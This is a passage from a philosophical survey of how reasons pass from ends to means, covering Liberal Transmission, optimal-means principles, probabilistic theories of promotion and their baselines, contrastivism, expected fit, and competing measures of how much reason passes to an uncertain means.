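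They may also need Schroeder's help to defend their own view. Suppose that the president has run out of pills and that only the missile would cure the headache. Launching it is then a necessary means, so Necessary Means Transmission, which they accept, implies that the president has a reason to launch it. This sounds almost as bad as it did when there were pills. They could reply that the missile is now the only thing that would help the headache, whereas it adds nothing when there are pills. But someone who accepts a very weak reason to launch without pills may not find it much harder to accept one with them.

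### How a reason can subvert itself

The chain that leads from making a friend happy to killing him has a different problem. Each claim about means is true, but a means to a means need not be a means to the end. Killing your friend would help with the theft, and the theft would help with the present, but killing him would not make him happy. Matthew Bedke named this the problem of subversion and credited the point to James Dreier.

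Liberal Transmission, as Kiesewetter and Gertken state it, avoids the problem because only final reasons generate instrumental ones. Whether you have a reason to steal the money therefore depends on whether stealing it would help to make your friend happy, not on your reason to buy a present. Stealing it might help, if he never found out, but killing him would not.

The same repair deals with one of Rippon's examples. You may have a reason to get money to buy a lottery ticket, but you have no reason to get it by selling the lottery ticket you already have. Selling your ticket would get you money, but it would not improve your chances in the lottery. The repair does not help with the racist joke or the missile, since launching the missile would end the headache. Even in the original example, it leaves you with a reason to steal from your friend. So it removes reasons to take means that serve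 no final end, but not reasons to take terrible means that serve one.

Limiting the rule to sufficient means, as Way does, would not obviously have the same effect. Buying a present may be sufficient to make your friend happy as things stand, but only because he is alive to receive it. Raz's principle has some protection, because your reason to steal from your friend is presumably outweighed by reasons not to, and on Raz's view a defeated reason doesn't pass to anything else.

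### Several ways to the same end

Given these problems, Liberal Transmission needs a good argument in its favor, and Kiesewetter and Gertken discuss three. The simplest is that people usually have several ways to do what they have final reason to do, and they often seem to have reasons to pursue those ways. Necessary Means Transmission can't account for these reasons, so a more generous principle must be true.

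They agree that something more generous is true but deny that it has to be Liberal Transmission. They propose three other principles:

- Best Means Transmission: if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to do whatever is a necessary part of every optimal sufficient means to it.
- Optimal Means Transmission: if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to do whatever is a necessary part of at least one optimal sufficient means to it.
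- Generic Instrumental Reason: if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to take means to it.

The trip to Oxford shows how these principles differ. Suppose that your reason to be there is final, that the train and the bus are equally good and better than anything else, and that the bus leaves from the railway station. Every optimal way of getting to Oxford then involves going to the station, so Best Means Transmission gives you a reason to go to the station. It gives you no reason to buy a train ticket, because you could go by bus. Optimal Means Transmission gives you a reason to buy a train ticket and a reason to buy a bus ticket. Neither principle gives you a reason to ask your friend for a lift, which is a worse way to travel. Liberal Transmission gives you a reason to do each of these things. Generic Instrumental Reason gives you a reason to do something that will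 help you get to Oxford, and you can comply with it by taking the train, the bus or the lift.

Kiesewetter and Gertken don't define "optimal", but they suggest that a good means is effective, doesn't waste the person's time or effort, and leaves her able to do other things she has final reason to do. A slower means can therefore be better overall if the faster one would close off a valuable option. This is why their principles give the president no reason to launch the missile when pills are available. The missile would cure the headache, but launching it would go against almost every other final reason the president has.

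The principles about best and optimal means extend Necessary Means Transmission. A necessary means is part of every way of achieving the end, including every optimal way, so Necessary Means Transmission follows from Best Means Transmission. Whatever is part of every optimal way is also part of at least one, so Best Means Transmission follows from Optimal Means Transmission. It is less clear whether Generic Instrumental Reason also follows from them. It would follow if taking some means or other were a necessary means to the end, but that depends on whether an action can be a means to its own performance. Kiesewetter and Gertken are optimistic but leave the question open.

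### Some means and each means

Someone might object that Generic Instrumental Reason amounts to Liberal Transmission, because if you have a reason to take means to being in Oxford, and asking for a lift is a way of doing so, then you have a reason to ask for a lift. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that this inference works only if reasons pass to every means, or at least to every way of doing what one has reason to do. The first claim is Liberal Transmission itself. The second is weaker, but it also implies that anyone with a reason to tell a joke has a reason to tell a racist one. So neither can be assumed in an argument about whether Liberal Transmission is true.

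Almost everyone accepts the distinction for "ought". Schroeder gives the example of someone who ought to buy a gallon of milk when the shop has two brands. It follows that she ought to buy one or the other, but not that she ought to buy brand A, or that she ought to buy brand B. Raz agrees that a duty to be in Oxford by noon is not a duty to buy a train ticket, but he thinks it does give you a reason to buy one. The dispute is about this difference between reasons and duties.

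Rippon thinks Raz's view is appealing because of how we understand the English word "or". If the instructions on a ready meal are to microwave it for four minutes or bake it for thirty, you will take this to mean that microwaving is fine and that baking is fine. Similarly, "you can have milk or lemon in your tea" means that you can have milk and that you can have lemon. So if a friend says you have a reason to take the train or the bus, you will probably take her to mean that you have a reason to take the train and a reason to take the bus, though no reason to take both.

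But your reason to be in Oxford doesn't by itself support that claim. On Rippon's account, it supports only a reason to make sure that you do at least one of the things that would get you there. Similarly, it is necessary that either it is raining or it isn't, but it is not necessary that it is raining, or necessary that it isn't. Rippon concludes that you could have a reason to do one thing or another without having a reason to do either in particular. If you hear "or" in the ordinary conversational way, you can conclude that there is a reason for each option, but only because you have already assumed it.

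Rippon's diagnosis explains why someone might accept the inference without noticing that it needs support. It doesn't prove that the conclusion is false, and Raz argues directly for it in the case of Annabel and *Lord Jim*. Optimal Means Transmission also gives you a reason for each option when the options are equally good, as with the two ticket counters at the Talking Heads concert. Its supporters need only add that these are what Kiesewetter calls optional reasons, so you can ignore the reason to use one counter without loss if you use the other.

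### Swimming to the island

An argument for Liberal Transmission that is harder to answer, inspired by Bedke, concerns means that are clearly not the best. In Kiesewetter and Gertken's example, you can rescue a person on an island that is miles away. You could get there quickly by boat, or you could swim, which would take several hours and be extremely exhausting. It seems clear that you have more reason to swim than to do nothing, and if so, you must surely have some reason to swim. Since swimming is neither an optimal means nor part of one, only Liberal Transmission seems to explain that reason.

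The claim must be limited to cases where your reason for the end is undefeated and stronger than your reasons against the means. You don't have more reason to launch the missile than to put up with the headache, because the objections to launching are stronger than your reason to avoid pain. And if rescuing the person on the island would stop you from rescuing your own children on the mainland, you may have no more reason to swim than to stay where you are.

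Kiesewetter and Gertken accept the claim with these limits, but they argue that "more reason" has two meanings. Suppose you have promised to help your neighbour Paul in his garden. You also have a weaker reason to help George, whose gardening would be less tiresome with company. But your ex-spouse will be at Paul's, and your turning up would cause so much trouble that you should stay away. You have more reason to help George in the sense that helping him is the better choice overall, even though the considerations in favour of helping Paul, taken by themselves, are stronger and so give you more reason to help Paul in another sense.

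Only this second sense implies that there is a reason for the favoured action. You have more reason to touch your nose, which is pointless and harmless, than to kill an innocent person, but only because the reasons against killing are so strong. It doesn't follow that you have any reason to touch your nose.

You can therefore have more reason to swim than to do nothing, even if nothing counts in favour of swimming in particular. You have a final reason to save the person, so by Generic Instrumental Reason you have a reason to take means to saving her. That is also a reason against taking no means, and it is stronger than your reasons against swimming, such as the exhaustion, so swimming is the better choice. If the argument for Liberal Transmission instead uses "more reason" in the second sense, it assumes that something counts in favour of swimming in particular, which is the point in dispute.

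This reply depends on the rule that a reason for an action is an equally strong reason against anything incompatible with that action. Kiesewetter used the same rule to defend Necessary Means Transmission, but White rejects the rule. Someone who agrees with White needs another explanation of why it is better to swim than to do nothing, and Liberal Transmission would be an obvious candidate.

### Acting for a reason

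The last argument developed from Raz's remarks about what makes a choice intelligible. Betty decides to live in a metropolis because it has many more cultural activities than the alternative. Modern dance is the only one that regularly interests her, but her choice still makes sense to other people. Raz infers that Betty acts for a reason, and that everyone else has the same reason whether or not they act on it. Broome objects that an action can be intelligible without there being any reason for it, as when someone acts on a mistaken belief that she has a reason.

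Kiesewetter and Gertken set mistaken beliefs aside and state the argument in a form that avoids Broome's objection:

1. If a person does something because she is aware that it is a means to what she has final reason to do, she acts for a reason.
2. If a person acts for a reason because her awareness of some fact guides her, that fact is a reason for what she does.
3. So the fact that an action is a means to what a person has final reason to do is a reason for that action.

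They accept the first premise and reject the second. Their best argument concerns Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay because it has no more reason to eat one than the other. The donkey has a decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, but no decisive reason to eat the pile on the left. It could still have eaten that pile for a decisive reason, because that would have been a way of doing what it had decisive reason to do. They argue that if a decisive reason can guide an action even when there is no decisive reason for that action in particular, weaker reasons can do the same.

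They also return to the president. They think he has no reason to launch the missile, but he would be acting for a reason if he launched it to cure his headache. This example will not persuade anyone who agrees with Schroeder that the president has a very weak reason to launch it. The donkey is better evidence, since everyone agrees that it has no decisive reason to prefer the pile on the left.

In place of the second premise, Kiesewetter and Gertken suggest that when a person acts for a reason in this way, her action is a way of doing something she has reason to do. Together with Generic Instrumental Reason, this is enough to explain Betty's choice if she has final reason to pursue cultural activities. Moving to the metropolis is one way of taking means to them, so she can move there for a reason even if she has no reason to choose the metropolis in particular.

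## When an action makes an end more likely

Rhys would like a new bicycle, and one is the prize in a raffle with 500 tickets. He is sure to win if he buys every ticket and can't win if he buys none. Elson uses this example in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* to examine the cases in between. Buying 50 tickets is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning, yet Rhys seems to have a reason to buy 50 and a stronger reason to buy 100. The obvious explanation is that each extra ticket makes him more likely to win.

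Money and power often help by improving the chance of achieving an end. If reasons for an end pass to whatever makes it more likely, it is easy to argue from almost any end to a reason for power. Philosophers usually discuss this idea as a theory of promotion, the relation between an action and an end it advances. On the probabilistic theory, an action promotes an end by making it more likely to be achieved.

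### Must a means raise the probability of its end?

Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, argues that an action is a means to an end only if it raises the probability of the end. A lucky golf shot seems to be a counterexample. Ann wants a hole in one but slices the ball. A slice is normally less likely to go in than a clean shot, but this one does. Her slice seems to have caused the hole in one, so it looks like a means to it, even though it lowered the probability.

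Bedke replies that the answer depends on exactly what Ann did. If the action was slicing the ball in precisely the way she did, it made a hole in one very likely, and on some theories of objective probability certain. But a means has to be something the agent controls, and most golfers can't choose to slice a ball in precisely that way. If the action was just slicing the ball, Ann could do that at will, but slices hardly ever go in, which weakens the claim that slicing as such caused the hole in one. It is hard to describe a single action that Ann controls and that causes the end without making it more likely.

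Bedke admits that someone might come up with a better counterexample. We would then need two conditions for being a means, one for actions that bring the end about and one for actions that only make it more likely, and perhaps two accounts of how reasons pass to them. He would weigh the counterexample against the simplicity of a single condition. If the theory is about reasons, there is also the more direct reply that nobody would have told Ann on the tee that her wish for a hole in one was a reason to slice, whatever we say about the slice afterwards.

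An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some evidence that causing an end is not enough to give an action support. A doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. If she also gives Drug 2, it will first neutralize Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug that relieves the pain. Drug 2 would help cause the relief, but the patient will get relief without it. Even a slight drawback to giving Drug 2 seems to be enough to decide against it, which suggests that there was no reason to give it. The probabilistic theory explains this easily, because giving Drug 2 doesn't make relief any more likely.

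Eden Lin makes a similar argument about a button that gives a mild electric shock and would bring about something that will happen anyway. Bedke agrees with Lin's conclusion but not with the argument. Someone who thinks that causing an end is enough to give a reason for an action could say that the end supports doing nothing as strongly as pressing the button, since it comes about either way. The shock would then be enough to decide against pressing, even if there were a strong reason to press.

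### Is raising the probability enough?

Niko Kolodny describes a boxer who has a "tell", a movement he makes whenever he is about to throw a punch. He is more likely to land a punch just after making the movement than at other times. But the movement is a sign that a punch is coming, and it doesn't seem to be a means to landing one.

If the boxer can't control the movement, it isn't an action of the relevant kind. If he can, Bedke's answer is that the probability of landing a punch is higher given the tell, but it is higher because he throws the punch, not because of the tell. Bedke therefore requires that the probability be higher at least partly in virtue of the action. He notes that this requirement also bears on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box and leave a second one behind. Leaving the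 second box is excellent evidence that the million is there, but arguably doesn't make that more likely, so it may not be the best means to getting the most money.

Bedke reports that Kolodny's own solution is to count an action as a means only if it has a positive probability of helping to bring about the end. The boxer's tell has no chance of helping, so it is not a means.

Bedke objects with a case about missile defence. A rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and the defenders have already fired one interceptor, which has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. They can now do one of three things:

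- Do nothing, which leaves the chance of stopping the warhead at 0.5.
- Fire a second interceptor, which has a 0.5 chance of succeeding if the first one misses. This raises the overall chance to 0.75.
- Send an electromagnetic pulse, which has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the interceptor reaches it. This raises the overall chance to 0.7, because the interceptor still has even odds if the pulse fails.

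The second interceptor gives the best chance of stopping the warhead. But it can help only if the first one misses, so the probability that it will help is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), while the probability that the pulse will help is 0.4. If we have more reason to take an action the more likely it is to help, the defenders have more reason to send the pulse than to launch the second interceptor, which Bedke thinks is the wrong result.

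Kolodny could avoid this problem by reading "helping to bring about" broadly, as he wants to. Bedke allows that a broad enough reading might make the two conditions equivalent. Kolodny could also keep his clause as a test of whether an action is a means, which the interceptor and the pulse both pass, and measure the strength of the reason in some other way. So the case is a problem for one way of measuring strength rather than for the clause itself.

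Bedke has a more general argument against requiring a means to do more than raise the probability of an end. Suppose Alice wants to pass an exam and win a holiday, and must choose between actions X and Y. X raises her chance of passing by 0.5 and her chance of the holiday by 0.99, while Y raises each by 0.5. Now suppose a means must also have some further feature, which X lacks with respect to the holiday. The holiday then gives Alice no reason to do X, so she has more reason to do Y, although X is just as good for the exam and much better for the holiday. If her ends are what ultimately matter, it is hard to see why the further feature should count for so much.

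Bedke's own "in virtue of" requirement avoids this argument because it defines what counts as raising the probability of an end, rather than excluding some of the actions that raise it. By that definition, the boxer's tell doesn't raise the probability.

### More likely than what?

An action that makes an end more likely must make it more likely than some baseline. Fischer, in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, calls the problem of identifying this baseline the Baseline Question. According to the probabilistic theory, an action promotes a goal if and only if the probability of the goal given the action is greater than the baseline, B. Philosophers have proposed many values for B, and nearly all have odd consequences.

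Mark Schroeder suggested comparing the action with doing nothing. This works well for umbrellas, since opening one in the rain makes you more likely to stay dry than doing nothing would. But it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing, and Daan Evers pointed out that on this view nobody can ever have a reason to do nothing, because doing nothing can't make a goal more likely than doing nothing does. Yet if someone will pay you £1,000 to do nothing for ten minutes, you surely have a reason to do nothing. Elson calls this the problem of the sticky baseline, where an action that only matches the baseline can never count as promoting a goal, however good it is.

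Elson also partially defends Schroeder's baseline. If there can be reasons against actions too, you have a reason against doing anything that would lose you the £1,000. You therefore have most reason to do nothing. That is the right advice, but the argument for it is odd, because you have no reason in favour of doing nothing.

To judge whether an action makes an end more likely, Stephen Finlay compared doing the action with not doing it. Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo replied with a case in which a woman called Debbie has three buttons in front of her. Buttons A and B would each satisfy the same desire of hers, and C would not. She pushes A, and if she hadn't, she would have pushed B. Her desire was therefore certain to be satisfied whether or not she pushed A, so on Finlay's baseline pushing A didn't promote it, even though pushing A is what satisfied it.

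The trouble is that "not doing it" can mean something different for each option. In one of Bedke's examples, a writer wants to finish a paper and has a 0.75 chance of finishing it at home or in a coffee shop, 0.50 in the park and 0.25 at the cinema. She is going to the coffee shop. If she weren't, she would go to the cinema, so going to the coffee shop raises her chance from 0.25 to 0.75 and is an excellent means. But if she didn't stay at home, she would go to the coffee shop, so staying at home doesn't raise her chance at all. On this baseline, only one of two equally good options is a means.

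Lin's baseline is the probability of the goal just before the action. This may be the most natural proposal, since promoting something seems to mean making it more likely than it already was. But how likely a goal already is depends partly on what the agent is likely to do. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, illustrates the problem with Artie, an academic who wants tenure and is choosing how often to publish:

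| Artie's plan | Probability that he adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before he chooses, his probability of getting tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.911. If he decides to publish sporadically, it falls to 0.75. On Lin's baseline, publishing sporadically therefore counts against his goal, even though it gives him a good chance of tenure and publishing nothing would give him almost none. Sharadin finds this absurd. *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, by Sharadin and Dellsén, gives the original version of the case, in which a conscientious runner's chance of finishing a marathon is about 0.856 before he chooses a training programme and 0.2 if he trains only sporadically.

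Lin is aware of cases like these and thinks it may be worth accepting the results. This is understandable, since people who know Artie would say he was damaging his prospects if he started to publish sporadically. But his prospects look good only because everyone expects him to publish regularly, and it seems strange that a lazier colleague would have a reason to publish sporadically that Artie lacks because he is conscientious.

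Elson extends the point with a case in which Debbie has just two buttons, one that satisfies her desire and one that doesn't. If there is a tiny chance that she will push the wrong one, she has a reason to push the right one. But if she is certain to push the right one, her desire is already certain to be satisfied, and on Lin's baseline her reason disappears. Her having a reason then can't explain why she was certain to push it. Likewise, an agent that was certain to gather money for the sake of some goal would have no reason to gather it.

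Schroeder also described his baseline as the status quo, which Bedke treats as a separate proposal. If the writer is already at home working, that is the status quo, so staying there can't raise her chance above it. But sometimes people are already taking the best means to their ends and should carry on.

We could instead compare each option with the average of the others. Suppose the writer's chance of finishing her paper is 0.75 at home, 0.50 at the park and 0.25 at the cinema. The average for home and the cinema is 0.50, so going to the park is not a means. If her chance at home fell to 0.74, the average would be 0.495 and going to the park would become a means, although nothing about the park had changed. Averages also depend on how we count the options. In one of Elson's examples, he can give you £100, £20 or £1 to spend on lottery tickets. Whether giving you £20 is above average may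 depend on whether he has only a pound coin in his other pocket or also some smaller coins that add up to a pound.

Finally, we could set the baseline at zero, so that an action is a means if it gives the end any chance at all. Bedke thinks Kolodny does this. The "in virtue of" requirement prevents every action from counting as a means to something that was going to happen anyway. But suppose that before the writer chooses, her chance of finishing the paper is 0.5. Staying at home would raise it to 0.9, going to the park would leave it at 0.5, and going to the cinema would reduce it to 0.1. Going to the cinema still leaves her some chance, so with a baseline of zero it counts as a means to finishing the paper, although it is the worst of the three options.

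### The worst thing you could do

Bedke's solution is to compare each option with the one that makes the end least likely. With the original figures, the baseline is the cinema (0.25), so staying at home and going to the park are both means to finishing the paper, but going to the cinema is not. Adding a better option, such as a quiet library, doesn't change this. Sporadic publishing counts as a means to tenure because Artie has the worse option of publishing nothing. Doing nothing can also count as a means, if another option would make the end less likely.

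What the agent is about to choose doesn't affect the baseline, but what she will do later can affect the probabilities. Bedke imagines that if the writer stays at home, she will probably play video games, so her chance of finishing the paper is 0.5. If she goes to the park, she will be injured and have a 0.75 chance of finishing it, probably in hospital. She has more reason to go to the park than to stay at home, even though she would be certain to finish if she stayed at home and worked. Bedke says that if "stay at home and work" is also listed as an option, she may have most reason to do that. The result therefore depends on whether a whole course of action can count as one option. Much of the disagreement between actualists and possibilists about the patient who would waste her day off is over the same question.

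Adding a worse option to the list can also turn an action into a means. Suppose the writer could throw her laptop into a lake, leaving her with no chance of finishing. Going to the cinema would then give her a better chance than the worst option, so it would become a means to finishing the paper. Bedke calls his account "highly menu dependent" and is conflicted about it for this reason. The zero baseline, his close second choice, doesn't have this feature. Menu dependence also affects the doctor's choice. If she must give Drug 1, giving Drug 2 as well makes no difference and is not a means to relieving the pain. If she could also give nothing, giving both drugs is as good a means as giving Drug 1 alone.

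Elson defends nearly the same baseline under the name minimal probabilism. On his view, an action promotes a goal if at least one other thing the agent can do would make the goal less likely. He thinks this is the right way to understand Debbie's buttons. Pushing A promotes her desire if she can push button C, however unlikely she is to push it. If C is locked in a glass case, she will get what she wants whatever she does, so nothing she does promotes her desire.

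This second verdict is harder to accept when the agent does something dramatic. Suppose Smith will certainly die by the end of the century. If you shoot him today, Elson's view implies that you have promoted his death today but not his death by the end of the century. Elson accepts this and thinks any probabilist must. I would put it slightly differently. Your shot causes his death, but the theory is about which actions an end supports, not which actions cause the end.

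The larger cost of a baseline this low is that it makes reasons very cheap. Suppose you have $10,000, want to have $20,000 in ten years, and can do five things:

- Invest all the money, with a 0.7 chance of success.
- Put it in a savings account (0.3).
- Do nothing (0.1).
- Give half of it to charity (0.05).
- Give all of it to charity (0.01).

Minimal probabilism implies that your wish to double your money gives you a reason to do everything on the list except give it all away. You would even have a reason to give away half. Elson says this reason is real but usually pointless or misleading to mention, which is close to Schroeder's explanation of the reason to eat your car.

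Elson tries to reveal the reason by adding a second goal. Suppose you also badly want to be on your old college's list of donors, and any donation will do. Giving half is now clearly better than giving everything, because it leaves you more likely to double your money. He concludes that your wish to double your money counts in favor of giving half.

This doesn't quite follow. Kiesewetter and Gertken could repeat what they said about swimming to the island, that one option can be better than another even if nothing counts in favor of it in particular. Your wish to double your money is a reason against giving everything away, and that is enough to explain why you should give half. Elson's view also doesn't reduce the number of objectionable reasons. Launching the president's missile would make relief from the headache more likely than putting up with it would, so on this view there is a reason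 to launch.

Minimal probabilism also implies that the same goal can count both for and against the same action. Putting the money in a savings account is better than giving it away and worse than investing it, so you have a reason to do it and a reason not to. Elson defends this with the example of someone who just wants the strongest coffee she can find. There is weak coffee in the bathroom, fairly strong coffee in the study and espresso in the kitchen. The coffee in the study is a reason to go there, given what is in the bathroom, and a reason not to, given what is in the kitchen. This is plausible, but it sounds a lot like saying that she has a reason to go to the study rather than the bathroom and a reason to go to the kitchen rather than the study.

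Elson points out that we could do without a baseline and rank the options by how likely they make the goal. The higher an option ranks, the more the goal supports it. Most of the proposed baselines give the same ranking, since they compare every option with the same number. They differ in how far down the ranking an option can be and still have a reason in its favor. Elson regards giving up the baseline as a last resort, because we could then say only whether there is more reason for one action than for another, not whether there is a reason for a given action.

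### One thing rather than another

Contrastivists think we should always have understood reasons in terms of such comparisons. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, uses an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Julia's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not a reason to bake it rather than a lemon cake.

Sharadin and Dellsén apply the idea to promotion. On the simplest version, doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if and only if the goal is more likely given the first than given the second. Debbie promotes her desire by pushing A or B rather than C, but not by pushing A rather than B. Artie promotes his goal of getting tenure by publishing sporadically rather than never, but not by publishing sporadically rather than regularly. These claims seem right, and we can reach them without a baseline.

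People do say that buying a lottery ticket promotes your goal of winning, without naming an alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such remarks as shorthand for a comparison with an alternative set by the conversation, usually just not doing the thing in question. Elson finds this unsatisfying in Debbie's case, because pushing A clearly seems to promote her desire, whatever anyone has been talking about. He also argues that the main reason to accept contrastivism is that all the baselines fail, so a successful baseline would undercut it.

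Elson also objects to Snedegar's view that a goal gives you a reason to choose an option from a set only if that option promotes the goal better than every other option in the set. On this view, if Rhys can buy any number of tickets up to 500, his wish for the bicycle gives him a reason to buy 500 but no reason to buy 499. Snedegar can reply that Rhys does have a reason to buy 499 when the only alternative is to buy none. But then whether he has a reason to buy 499 depends on the alternatives, and the same would be true of a reason to acquire money or power.

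That may be less of a drawback than it seems, because Bedke's and Elson's accounts depend on the alternatives too. They compare each option with the worst one, but their conclusions leave the comparison out. The contrastive account includes the comparison in the claim itself, where it is harder to overlook. Moving from "there is a reason to get rich rather than destitute" to "there is a reason to get rich" drops information that might matter.

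Since 2019 there has been little direct engagement between these two approaches. In a more recent paper, Sharadin still recommends contrastivism and mentions Elson's view in a note as another possible solution. Sharadin seems to assume there that, on Elson's view, an action must outrank all the alternatives to promote a goal, but it only has to outrank one.

### Goals that nobody can achieve

If promoting a goal means making success more likely, nobody can promote a goal that is certain to fail. Sharadin thought that people sometimes can, and in 2015 he proposed an alternative. His example is an extreme ascetic, who wants none of her desires to be satisfied. Her probability of success is zero whatever she does, because success would satisfy one of her desires. Suppose someone offers her a pill that will frustrate most of her desires. Sharadin thinks she has a reason to take it, because it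 would bring her closer to having no satisfied desires.

He explains this in terms of fit, which is how closely the world matches the content of a goal. If your goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which you have counted 99 per cent of them fits it better than one in which you have counted half. On this account, an action promotes a goal if the world fits the goal better after the action.

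An action can promote a goal without improving the fit. If you want $100 and spend a dollar on a lottery ticket, you will probably end up a dollar further from your goal, yet buying the ticket seems to promote it. Sharadin therefore proposed at first that an action promotes a goal if it either improves the fit or raises the probability of success.

Sharadin and Dellsén later rejected this combination, partly because it offers no way to compare a large gain in fit with a small gain in probability. The two can also conflict. Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. If she swaps them all for one of the 100 tickets in a lottery for 100 bars, her chance of having 100 bars rises from zero to 1 per cent. If she instead starts with 49 of the tickets and swaps them all for a single bar, the fit improves. The combination therefore implies that both swaps promote her goal, although both are plainly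 bad for it.

Their solution uses expected fit, which is the sum, over an action's possible outcomes, of how well each outcome fits the goal multiplied by its probability given the action. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if its expected fit is greater. Suppose that fit rises in proportion to the number of bars, from 0 for none to 1 for 100. Annie's 49 bars have a fit of 0.49, and a single ticket has an expected fit of 0.01, so the first swap doesn't promote her goal. The second swap doesn't either, because it exchanges an expected fit of 0.49 for a fit of 0.01.

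Critics doubt that impossible goals give anyone reasons. Lin, like DiPaolo and Behrends in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, suggests that the ascetic probably also wants to have as few satisfied desires as possible, and that this desire gives her a reason to take the pill. Sharadin and Dellsén ask us to suppose that she has no such desire and must choose between two pills, one of which would frustrate one more desire than the other. They find it bewildering to say that she has no more reason to take the stronger pill, while Elson finds this "wholly natural".

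Since these intuitions conflict, Elson looks for a case in which a neighbouring desire is unlikely. He imagines being in Montreal and wanting to drive across Canada to watch the sun set over the Pacific, but the world has run out of fuel and he has only enough to reach Saskatchewan. A world where he drives halfway seems closer to the one he wants than a world where he stays in Montreal, but he has no reason to set off. Similarly, someone whose greatest wish is to visit another star has no reason to take a lift to the top of a tall building.

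A supporter of fit could answer that driving halfway doesn't improve the fit, because the goal is to see the sunset and driving halfway achieves none of that. But they would then need a principled way to decide when getting closer to a goal improves the fit, and Elson thinks it would be hard to find one that still gives the ascetic a reason to take her pill.

The idea works better for goals that clearly come in degrees. Dellsén has since proposed, in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, that promoting scientific progress is roughly a matter of increasing expected progress, whichever theory of progress is correct. A research programme that achieves half its aims has usually achieved something, unlike a driver who runs out of fuel in Saskatchewan.

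## How much reason passes to an uncertain means

Nora's boiler has broken, and she has a reason of strength 10 to get her landlord to repair it before winter. The chance of a repair is 0.8 if she hires a solicitor, 0.5 if she writes to the landlord herself, and 0.1 if she waits, since he may send a plumber anyway. Her reason to hire the solicitor seems weaker than her reason to get the repair, because the solicitor may fail, but stronger than her reason to write.

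Philosophers have proposed several measures of the strength that passes to a means in cases like this. Below, p(E) is the probability of the end before the person chooses, and p(E|M) is its probability given that she takes the means.

- Weight times probability: multiply the strength of the reason for the end by p(E|M). This is the simplest version of Niko Kolodny's view.
- Gain over the worst option: Bedke multiplies the strength of the reason for the end by the amount by which p(E|M) exceeds the probability of the end given the least promising option.
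- Gain over the prior: multiply the strength of the reason for the end by the amount by which p(E|M) exceeds p(E).
- Likelihood ratio: Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, divides p(M|E), the probability that the person took the means given that the end came about, by p(M|not-E), the probability that she took it given that the end did not come about.

The last two also depend on how likely Nora is to choose each option. Suppose she hires the solicitor with probability 0.1, writes with probability 0.5, and waits with probability 0.4. Then p(E) is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.37. The probability that she hires the solicitor and gets the repair is 0.08, so p(M|E) for the solicitor is 0.08 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.216. The probability that she hires him and gets no repair is 0.02, so p(M|not-E) is 0.02 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.032. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6.8.

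| Option | Weight times probability | Gain over the worst option | Gain over the prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a solicitor | 8 | 7 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Write a letter | 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | −2.7 | 0.19 |

All four measures rank the options in the same order, as they always will for a single end, because each rises with p(E|M). But the first measure gives a weak reason to wait, Bedke's gives none, and the other two give a reason not to wait (a likelihood ratio below 1 counts against an action).

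The likelihood ratio also has a different scale. It can be any positive number, with 1 as the neutral point, whereas the other measures never make the reason for a means stronger than the reason for the end. Stegenga gives no rule for combining the ratio with the strength of the reason for the end. Multiplying the two would give Nora a reason of strength 68 to hire the solicitor, though her reason to get the repair has a strength of 10.

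Now suppose Nora has almost decided on the solicitor, so the chance that she hires him is 0.9 and the chance of each other option is 0.05. The first two columns stay the same. But p(E) is now 0.75, so the solicitor's gain over the prior falls from 4.3 to 0.5 and his likelihood ratio from 6.8 to 1.3. Writing a letter now counts against the end on both measures, although the letter is as likely to work as before. Artie's publishing plans raised the same problem for the prior as a baseline, and the likelihood ratio has it too.

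### Stegenga's case for the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio comes from confirmation theory, which studies how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In Stegenga's simplest example, 80 per cent of people who lose weight have been exercising, compared with 60 per cent of those who don't lose weight. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3, so a reason to lose weight gives a moderate reason to exercise.

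Stegenga argues that the likelihood ratio improves on two rival rules. The first is that a reason passes to any action that leaves the end some chance. Your reason to live past midnight would then pass to drinking a lot of whiskey and ending the evening in a fight, because you would probably survive, but the fight is not a means to living past midnight. The second rule, positive relevance, is that a reason passes if and only if p(E|M) is greater than p(E). Kolodny objected that on this rule, the more likely you are to do something, the less reason you have to do it. Stegenga thinks that the likelihood ratio avoids this objection and gives better answers about lottery tickets and Broome's case of killing yourself to avoid hunger.

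These claims don't survive three checks, none of which is in his paper. The first is a short derivation. Bayes' theorem lets us rewrite the ratio as

p(M|E) ÷ p(M|not-E) = [p(E|M) ÷ p(not-E|M)] ÷ [p(E) ÷ p(not-E)].

The right-hand side is the odds of the end given the means, divided by the odds of the end beforehand. For Nora's solicitor it is 4 ÷ 0.587, which is 6.8 again. Odds go up whenever the probability goes up, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when p(E|M) is greater than p(E). The likelihood ratio and positive relevance can therefore disagree about how much reason passes to a means, but never about whether any does. (This assumes that none of the probabilities is 0 or 1.)

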